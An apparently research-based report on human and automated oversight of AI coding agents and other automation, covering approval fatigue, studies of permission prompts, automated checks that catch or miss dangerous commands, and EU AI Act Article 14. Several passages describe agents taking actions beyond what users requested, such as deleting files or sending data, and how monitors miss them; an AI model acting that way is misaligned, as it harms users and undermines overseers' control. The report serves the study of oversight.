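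Each approval prompt interrupts a programmer who is busy with something else. The agent waits for her answer, so she can finish a line of code first, which a ringing telephone might not allow. But the agent does nothing in the meantime, which gives her a reason to answer quickly. She also has to judge a step in a job whose earlier steps she probably didn't watch.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a double role in which the same person uses the agent to get work done and has to oversee it. The two roles conflict when a careful check delays the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews with software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and not from growing trust. A company that treats each approval as a sign of satisfaction could therefore be mistaken.

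Approval fatigue is the usual term for people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. It differs from the vigilance decrement, which affects people who are waiting for something to happen, because an approver responds constantly and nearly always in the same way.

Prompts also often show too little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A programmer may be able to read the command without knowing which files it will change. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 of the reports, 31 involved prompts that did not make the effects clear, and some involved both. Reports like these can't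 show how often such problems occur.

### Approving 97% of prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. A better measure of their review is whether they refuse the dangerous commands.

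Anthropic reports that users refuse 3% of commands but reject 39% of the agent's plans, which shows that they do not approve everything they see. But someone may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of caution.

Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These users may have decided the risk was acceptable, or they may just have been tired of responding to prompts.

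Experienced users give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more. Reporting on Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives these approximate figures:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | 20% | More than 40% |
| Work steps that the user interrupts | 5% | 9% |

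Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who have used the program about 750 times probably also give it different work than beginners do, and those who disliked it will have stopped using it.

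The published reasons suggest that most interruptions also had little to do with danger. The most common reason was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stepping in afterwards works well for code that a programmer can change back, but it is a poor substitute for approval when the agent is about to delete a database or send an email, because those actions may be impossible to undo.

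### One dangerous command per session

In its August 2026 test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

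The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and the automated check stopped 937 (89.0%). The testers' rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. For every ten dangerous commands, this means:

| | Stopped | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| People, early in a session | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| People, after 50 or more prompts | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| People, overall | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Automated check | 8.9 | 1.1 |

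Testers late in a session stopped less than a third as many commands as those early on, but fatigue can't be the main reason for the failures. Testers missed more than eight in ten commands even before they had seen many prompts, so keeping everyone as alert as at the start would have raised the overall share of commands stopped only from 14% to 17%.

Each tester saw a single dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to make the swap or how many testers were in each group, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline the prompts caused.

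The testers added little to the automated check. The published counts imply that both stopped 137 commands, the check alone stopped 800, the testers alone stopped six, and neither stopped the remaining 110. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0%, with the check alone, to 89.6%. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the check stopped but only 5% of those it missed, where a second opinion would have been most useful.

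Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. The company had a commercial interest in the outcome, because people who approve fewer actions can leave the agent running for longer. It also cited real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

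The test does not show how people behave when they have something to lose. The testers were not working on their own projects, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Others may have cared more about finishing the coding task they thought the study was about. A programmer responsible for a company's customer records might read prompts more carefully, but she might also see many more of them.

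Anthropic also did not report how often the testers and the check refused harmless commands. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the automated check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

Finally, the testers are a low standard of comparison. According to the same evaluation, the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. The test shows that an automated check can do much better than people who click through prompts, but not how it compares with an attentive expert who knows the system.

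### Code that looked fine

Reviewers can also fail when they make an effort. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the provided tests in two, and passed the tests but had a hidden defect in two. The instructions said that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

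Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result (39%). The table shows how far they got.

| Stage | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

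Two more participants fixed a defect in another way. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not.

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants had no evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five, they had the evidence on the screen but did not see what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but did not fix it. Most failures therefore came from checking the wrong things. Participants ran extra checks in 92% of the tasks, so a log of their activity would have looked reassuring.

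Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for the defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Employers might therefore learn more about the quality of a review by asking what the reviewer did than by asking for a confidence rating.

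Knowledge seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers. Some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which suggests that expertise does not fully protect against mistakes.

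Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first-round results. They aimed their checks better and interpreted what they found better, but they did not check more often. The feedback may have caused the improvement, or participants may simply have become used to the tasks.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful, though much of that caution may have faded after the agent completed one task correctly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

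### Asking people less often

One response to these results is to show people fewer prompts. The decline after 50 prompts supports this, as does the laboratory evidence that each interruption impairs the person's own work. But showing fewer prompts does not necessarily improve decisions.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of controlling an AI agent's actions among 113 people without a software background. They supervised the agent through a simulated day with 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and another left the decisions to an automated review. The third set a rule in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

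The rules reduced prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but the group with rules blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions. Its share was 20 percentage points lower than with approving each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points lower than with automated review (3 to 26). The rules did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

People mostly used the rules to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and later approved most of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Some people may have been happy with an action they hadn't requested, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. With only 18 actions, nobody had time to become as tired as a programmer after 50 prompts, so the study is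 better evidence about standing rules than about fatigue.

It also complicates Anthropic's comparison of people and machines. The published figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of unrequested actions, while the automated review blocked about 54%. People can evidently do about as well as a machine when the working day is short and a large share of the requests should be refused.

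### Giving people better evidence and more time

The other response is to help people make each decision well. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers who each made 12 decisions. Half the requests were unsafe, and many of these looked harmless unless the reviewer knew what the agent had done earlier. For example, a user might want an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the file the agent is about to send also contains the individual invoices.

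Each volunteer used one of four displays. The simplest described the action briefly, and the next added its exact details. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect. The last column gives d′, a measure of how well people tell signals from harmless cases, calculated here from the published totals.

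| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.4 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.6 |
| Linked events and combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.8 |

People with more evidence refused more unsafe requests and slightly more safe ones. The rise in d′ suggests that they became better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Linking the facts improved results by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so this further gain may be due to chance.

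People needed more time and effort to use better evidence. The median decision took twice as long with the fourth display as with the first, and people's ratings of their workload rose from 27 to 43 out of 100. The experiment didn't vary the available time separately, so it can't show whether extra time alone would help. The coding study leaves this unclear too. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the hidden defects they recognised and 5.8 on those they missed, but some of the difference must be time spent on repairs.

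More information can also create problems. According to Hossain and colleagues, a display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors. Supervision helped, mainly because people stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they had to watch the agent's written plan and its actions on a split screen, and often missed actions while switching between the two. They also became less aware of the manipulative designs.

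The rate at which people stop harmful actions varies widely between the studies:

| | Harmful or unrequested actions | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | One per session | 14% |
| Yan, approving each action | 7 of 18 | About 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, brief description | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked events | 6 of 12 | 76% |

The tasks and people differed, but the low figure for Anthropic's testers fits the earlier finding that people miss more signals when signals are rare. Better displays would therefore probably achieve less than 76% in normal use, where almost every request is harmless.

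Having people review every action would also be expensive. Suppose one action in 100 is dangerous, and reviewers spend 33 seconds on each decision and stop 76% of the dangerous actions. They would spend about 73 minutes for each dangerous action they stopped, or about 12 hours if only one action in 1,000 were dangerous. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports a similar argument by the researcher Cachon that as AI makes fewer mistakes, it costs an employer more to motivate people to inspect its work carefully.

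For this reason, asking reviewers less often and giving them better evidence work best together. Fifty prompts with poor evidence, at 16 seconds each, take about as long as 25 with good evidence at 33 seconds each, or 13 to 14 minutes. Choosing which prompts to drop is difficult. Yan's participants could only drop them in advance, by broad category, and mostly declined to.

An automated check can select individual actions for a person to review. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the check performs as it did in Anthropic's earlier evaluation. It would flag about eight of the dangerous actions and four of the harmless ones. A person could review these 12 in under seven minutes, compared with more than nine hours for all 1,000, and would have good reason to pay attention because most of them would be dangerous. But the person would never see the other two dangerous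 actions and might mistakenly approve some of the eight that were flagged.

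## Design principles and legal duties for human supervision

Employers and designers can prevent interruptions or change the work so that an interruption does less damage. The evidence favours changing the work, because the ward trials of a vest and of training found no fall in errors, whereas a timer in the simulated chemotherapy clinic greatly reduced injection errors. People who supervise machines need different help, because they have to notice a rare fault and then be able to act on it. EU law will require some of this help, but its wording is vague about how much.

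### People doing a task

The demands of the work should determine when a critical period starts and ends. The sterile cockpit rule uses altitude to mark this period, but a ward has no equivalent, so a hospital has to examine the task for stretches where the order of steps matters, a finished step leaves no trace and a mistake is hard to undo. For an intravenous drug, that might be the few minutes between drawing it up and labelling the bag. Colleagues will probably respect a three-minute period more readily than an hour-long one. The laboratory experiments support this choice of steps, but none of the randomised ward trials compared a short critical period with protection from interruption for a whole medication round.

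Messages that can wait should arrive after the critical period, or in batches. A hospital phone could hold routine calls until the nurse has labelled the bag, and a coding agent could save its minor questions and ask them together. Replacing three 20-second interruptions with a single 60-second one gives a nurse one chance to lose her place instead of three. On the curve that Monk and colleagues fitted, it would also cut total resumption time from 4.8 seconds to 1.8. Whether it would reduce errors is less certain, because each long interruption causes more errors than a short one. In the best evidence from real work, errors in the children's intensive care unit were more common after calls but not after texts, which nurses can read when they choose.

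Batching also delays messages. If they arrive at random and the phone releases them every half hour, the average message waits 15 minutes. A ward therefore needs a separate route for urgent calls, and it should define "urgent" in advance, as the Flight Safety Foundation did for flight attendants. Leaving the decision to the caller may not work well, since people in the experiment with a simulated nurse chose to interrupt 88% of the time.

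An interruption that can't wait should come with a few seconds' warning, so that a nurse, for example, can finish a step or note where she is. A colleague could stand in view until she looks up. The evidence for this is modest. In laboratory studies, a pause before the interruption helped people resume faster, but the pause took slightly longer than the time it saved. Such pauses have not been shown to prevent errors at work.

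The case for a visible marker of the last completed step is much stronger. It fits the memory research, and nurses in the chemotherapy simulation made fewer errors when software showed them which checks they had done, although they also had other remedies that may have helped. Where possible, the action itself should produce the marker. A pump's record of the dose it delivered is more reliable than a checkbox, which somebody can tick without doing the step. Checklist responses can be wrong in the same way. The first officer of Delta 1141 gave the correct response about the flaps even though they were not set.

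If there is no marker, the person can go back to the start of the current checklist section. In a section of six items that take five seconds each, this takes at most half a minute. Restarting works for checks, because repeating them does no harm, but it would be dangerous for actions. A nurse who repeated "add the drug to the bag" might give a double dose, and students in the laboratory were already prone to repeating a step after an interruption. Procedure writers should therefore specify which items a person may repeat. The recommendation to restart is based mainly on this reasoning, not on a trial.

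### Rationing alarms

An alarm is an interruption that a designer has chosen to allow, so it should be worth the attention it takes. How often it is right depends on how common faults are:

share of alarms that are real = (p × h) ÷ [p × h + (1 − p) × f],

where p is the share of checks with a fault, h is the share of faults that set off the alarm and f is the false alarm rate. Suppose that 1% of checks involve a fault, and the alarm catches 95% of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. Only 16% of alarms, or about one in six, will be real. If the designer makes the alarm less sensitive, so that it catches 85% of faults with a false alarm rate of 1%, nearly half will be real, but the alarm will miss three times as many faults.

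Designers can avoid some of this trade-off by matching each signal to the urgency of the event. A sound suits a fault that needs action within seconds, while a light or a line in a log is enough for one that can wait. When one failure sets off many alarms, the display can group them under their common cause. But removing sounds can also make messages easier to miss. The airline's messages to Northwest 188 flashed silently on a screen, and the pilots missed all eight.

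Alarm design also affects who gets the blame. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report on human oversight, discusses a controller who misses a critical alert and recommends asking why the system produced an unmanageable number of alerts, not only why the controller failed to act.

### What to automate, and how far

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a framework for deciding which functions to automate. They distinguish four functions, each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An infusion system could automatically measure a patient's breathing rate and judge how drowsy the patient is, but leave the nurse to choose the dose.

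The designer proposes a level of automation for each function, then asks how it would affect the person's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill. If the effects are acceptable, the designer considers how reliable the machine is and how serious a wrong action would be, and may then choose a lower level. Under this approach, an AI agent could read files and fix code by itself but would need approval to delete a database.

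FAA design guidance has a similar rule that designers should automate a function only if doing so improves the system's performance without reducing the user's involvement, awareness or performance. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid much useful automation, because people are nearly always less involved in a job when a machine does it. The rule makes more sense as a requirement that designers justify reducing the user's involvement.

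The framework is less useful for predicting what will happen. Onnasch and colleagues' analysis of 18 experiments found that people tend to cope worse with failures when the machine selects the action. However, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which people whose machine selected among the options had a lower workload and were more aware of the situation, though performance improved only slightly. Performance was worse when person and machine generated options together than when either did so alone, so designers cannot assume that sharing a function is a safe compromise. Jamieson and Skraaning add that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A designer can use the framework to decide what to test, but still has to run the tests with the people who will do the job.

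### Keeping supervisors practised and alert

Supervisors need to keep doing some of the work themselves. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially when others still hold them responsible for the result. It cites a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people who took back an automated monitoring task for ten minutes detected more of the automation's failures after they returned the task to it. This is direct evidence that a period of manual work helps, although it comes from a laboratory simulation.

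*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI agents written for the Australian government, suggests reserving a proportion of decisions for people. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular exercises without AI. They also suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, which should stop the agent's answer from influencing them. Neither team tested these measures on people who oversee agents.

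Supervisors should practise with failures as well as normal work, because routine practice is not enough to prepare them for an unusual emergency. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. EDPS attributes the pilots' failure to recover partly to inadequate training for flying without the automation. It also cites research in which seeing a machine fail during training reduced automation bias.

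Rotating people is the standard remedy for long watches. Mackworth's experiments support a change or a break after about half an hour, but real jobs vary too much for that to be a general rule. The person taking over also doesn't know what has been happening, which is why the plant operators Bainbridge described came in early. An employer can reduce this problem by overlapping the two shifts for a few minutes and scheduling the change for a quiet moment.

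### Planting faults to test the supervisor

If a supervisor reports no faults for a month, there may have been none, or the supervisor may have missed them all. An employer can tell which by planting faults. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts realistic images of weapons or other threats into X-ray pictures of bags at unpredictable intervals. Screeners find out immediately whether a threat was fictional and whether they missed it.

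Planted faults may also improve detection, because people report more signals when signals are common. In the earlier example, a watcher with a d′ of 2.5 who used the best criterion missed 72% of faults when 1% of cases had one, but only 36% when 10% did. If there were ten real faults among 1,000 cases and the employer added 100 planted ones that the watcher couldn't tell apart from real ones, the watcher would catch about six of the real faults instead of three. The watcher would also raise about 17 false alarms instead of one and spend time on the planted cases. These figures come from a formula. EDPS recommends the technique but does not report how much it improves detection at airports.

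An employer needs to plant many faults to measure detection rates accurately. If a reviewer catches eight out of ten, the true rate could be from about 44% to 97%. With 45 out of 50, the range narrows to about 78% to 97%. A month of results may therefore be informative for a team but not for one person. The test also measures only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. Reid and colleagues suggest adding real past cases that experts have first judged with plenty of time. The employer can then compare the experts' judgements with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

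Mitchell and colleagues propose treating a missed test as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is also surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff. Reviewers who feared this might learn to recognise the tests, or refuse anything doubtful to protect their score.

This method requires a safe way to plant faults. A false image on an airport baggage scanner delays a bag only briefly, and Anthropic's researchers could show testers a dangerous command without running it. Pilots need a simulator, because nobody should make an airliner's autopilot fail with passengers on board. Planting errors among an AI agent's approval prompts is closer to the baggage case, provided the software blocks the planted action even if the reviewer approves it.

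### Time, information and the power to stop

Detecting a fault is of little use if the supervisor can't act on it. EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they were overworked and had little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were supposed to review the notices but had targets for how many to issue.

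An employer has to allow enough time for each review and make sure that nobody suffers for stopping the system over what turns out to be a false alarm. More careful staff would not have solved either problem. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend a reviewer who does not benefit from approval. This is hard when a programmer supervises her own coding agent, because she wants the work finished.

Stopping an AI agent can also be technically difficult. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that an automatic shutdown works only if its designers anticipated the event that should trigger it. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there is none after the agent has sent a confidential email. Reid and colleagues note that when a person stops an agent, the other agents it started may carry on. They propose passing the stop signal to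 every agent and giving each one a time limit in case the signal fails.

A second reviewer can help if the decision is important enough. If two people each catch 60% of faults independently, together they catch 84%. They won't be independent if the second sees the first one's answer, or if both rely on the same misleading display. The EDPS therefore distinguishes between sequential review, in which the second person can examine the first one's reasoning, and parallel review, in which neither knows what the other decided. Parallel review protects better against shared mistakes, but somebody has to settle disagreements.

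### How many systems can one person supervise?

Researchers who study how one person controls several robots call the maximum number the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a machine can safely run without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it. If the neglect time is ten minutes and the interaction time is two, the person can attend to five other machines before the first needs help again. The fan-out, or number of machines one person can supervise, is therefore six.

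This assumes the machines' requests never overlap. Six machines that each need two minutes in every twelve would keep the person busy all the time, with no slack for two requests at once. The table shows what happens if requests come at random instead. It uses a standard queueing model in which each machine runs for ten minutes before it needs help and each request takes two minutes, both on average.

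| Machines | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, all requests | Requests that wait over five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 20 seconds | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 45 seconds | 4% |
| 4 | 47% | 1.3 minutes | 8% |
| 5 | 60% | 2.0 minutes | 13% |
| 6 | 72% | 2.8 minutes | 21% |

With six machines, about a fifth of requests wait more than five minutes. The delay is inefficient but not dangerous if the waiting machine has stopped safely, like a parked robotaxi. If a machine becomes dangerous after waiting five minutes, and the employer wants no more than one request in 20 to wait that long, the limit is three machines.

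Faults that occur together further reduce the number of machines one person can supervise. If a network failure affects all six machines at once and each takes two minutes to fix, the last one waits ten minutes, and the person can get to only three within five minutes. A planner who looks only at the average workload will miss this, because the person may have had plenty of spare time on every other day.

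Interaction time also includes the time it takes to understand what a machine has been doing. Adding one minute for this lowers the fan-out from six to about four. People may omit this time when they estimate how long a decision takes, particularly if they time someone who has been watching only one machine.

A high fan-out can even indicate poor supervision. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers took about 16 seconds per decision with a brief description and 33 seconds with the fullest evidence. If each AI agent works for four minutes between approval prompts, the formula gives a fan-out of about 16 agents with the brief description and eight with the fullest evidence. But reviewers who saw the brief description approved more than twice the share of unsafe requests, so a company that only maximised fan-out would choose the worse display.

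Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, with different limits for different levels of risk. The company would track how long requests wait, how long each decision takes and how many planted errors reviewers catch. If the workload exceeded the limit, the company would slow the agents down, pause the less important agents or add reviewers. This is a better basis for staffing than the formula because it takes the quality of decisions into account.

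### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal duty to design for human supervision is in the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education and border control, as well as safety components of some products.

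The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to ignore, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state, for example with a stop button. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no minimum detection rate or maximum workload.

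A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities. The exception covers some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

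A second article requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act barely obliges deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers design. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, but it is unclear whether this includes setting up a complicated review system. The duties also do not apply to many AI agents, because an agent can count as an AI system without being high-risk.

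None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Council approved a delay on 29 June 2026. The duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and to those built into other products, such as lifts and toys, from 2 August 2028. The European Commission says the delay will help ensure that technical standards are ready first. That is a reasonable argument for a duty this vague, but the delay also means that courts have had no opportunity to decide what "effectively" requires.

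### Is it enough to be aware of bias?

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the article's treatment of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names. The legislative history hardly explains why the Act names only this one. The provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, has the duty to enable awareness of the bias. But the bias also depends on tiredness, workload, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions, and the deployer controls most of these. A provider could add a warning to the manual and claim to have complied, while the deployer gave reviewers more cases than they could read.

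The European Commission's own experiment supports this criticism. The researchers warned professionals that relying on a biased system could lead them to discriminate, but the professionals followed the biased system as readily as the fair one. The experiment did not test the training a careful provider might offer, but it suggests that telling people about a problem may do little to prevent it.

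Warnings could also make people reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act may encourage providers to design systems that make people doubt them. Reviewers would then correct the system too often, which can be as harmful as correcting it too rarely. The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues already gave AI predictions too little weight.

The duty is also hard to enforce. A single wrong decision doesn't prove automation bias, because the reviewer could have made the same mistake without the machine. An experiment would be better evidence, but re-enacting the reviewer's work for a court would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on experts, who could look at the training materials or at how quickly a reviewer approved each case.

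Sometimes nobody can say whether a human reviewer made the right decision. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to an interview, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. But inviting one more woman would close the gap, and European discrimination law does not depend on this percentage. A reviewer who lets the result stand might be biased towards the machine or have made a sound judgement.

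### Twelve flawed assumptions

EDPS's criticism goes further than automation bias. It lists twelve common assumptions about human oversight that it considers unsafe:

| Subject | What people wrongly assume |
|---|---|
| The technology | It will meet only the conditions its designers expected. It will hand unusual cases to a person. |
| How people and machines interact | Automation does not influence people's judgement. A decision is not automated if a person supervises it. Supervisors have the authority to decide. People and machines do better together. Supervisors have the means to override the system. Explanations improve oversight. Oversight can make up for a system's faults. |
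| The people | They know what to do. They are able to do it. They have the right intentions. |

An explanation can make a bad recommendation more persuasive. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. The clinicians chose less accurately when the machine recommended the wrong treatment and gave a simple explanation. Explanations are therefore less useful than evidence that lets the clinician check the recommendation independently.

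A decision may legally count as automated even when a person is involved. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a case in which the EU's highest court considered whether a credit score had decided the outcome of a loan application, even though a person formally made the decision. A company could therefore comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

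Many of EDPS's examples are well-known failures, such as Robodebt and the Tempe crash. Like the accident files behind the sterile cockpit rule, they show how oversight can fail but not how often it does. EDPS also cites an audit that found Spanish police followed a system's assessment of domestic violence risk in 95% of cases. Like the high rates at which people approve AI agents' prompts, that figure alone can't show whether people were careless.

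### The case for keeping the duty

The EDPS wants to keep human oversight as one safeguard among several, though it recognises two dangers that could be seen as reasons to drop oversight and regulate only the machines. Oversight can make a bad system look acceptable, and it can leave a powerless employee to take the blame when something goes wrong. The EDPS also wants to ban systems that violate fundamental rights instead of relying on reviewers to correct them.

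The Act partly follows that approach. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that oversight is meant in particular for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and cybersecurity. Removing the duty would leave those risks in place and take away a reason for companies to pay for oversight, which they might otherwise cut. Uber, for example, took the second employee out of its test cars when no law required one.

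Much of Article 14 is also easier to enforce than the part about awareness, because an inspector doesn't have to prove what a reviewer was thinking. The inspector can press the stop button, ask a reviewer to reverse a decision, and check whether the display contains the information needed to judge the decision. Planting faults in the system could show whether the whole arrangement works.

Laux and Ruschemeier would keep the duty but interpret it as requiring results. They argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, providers and deployers should each have to take measures that reduce bias from the causes they control. They want the technical standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements can change as the evidence does. Testing every oversight arrangement would be the most reliable way to check compliance, but they doubt that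 lawmakers would impose the cost on all high-risk systems. A cheaper option is a checklist based on research, with experiments only for the most dangerous uses. The checklist would have to cover staffing and working conditions as well as the software, or it would repeat the mistake of assuming that a provider can solve bias with a warning.
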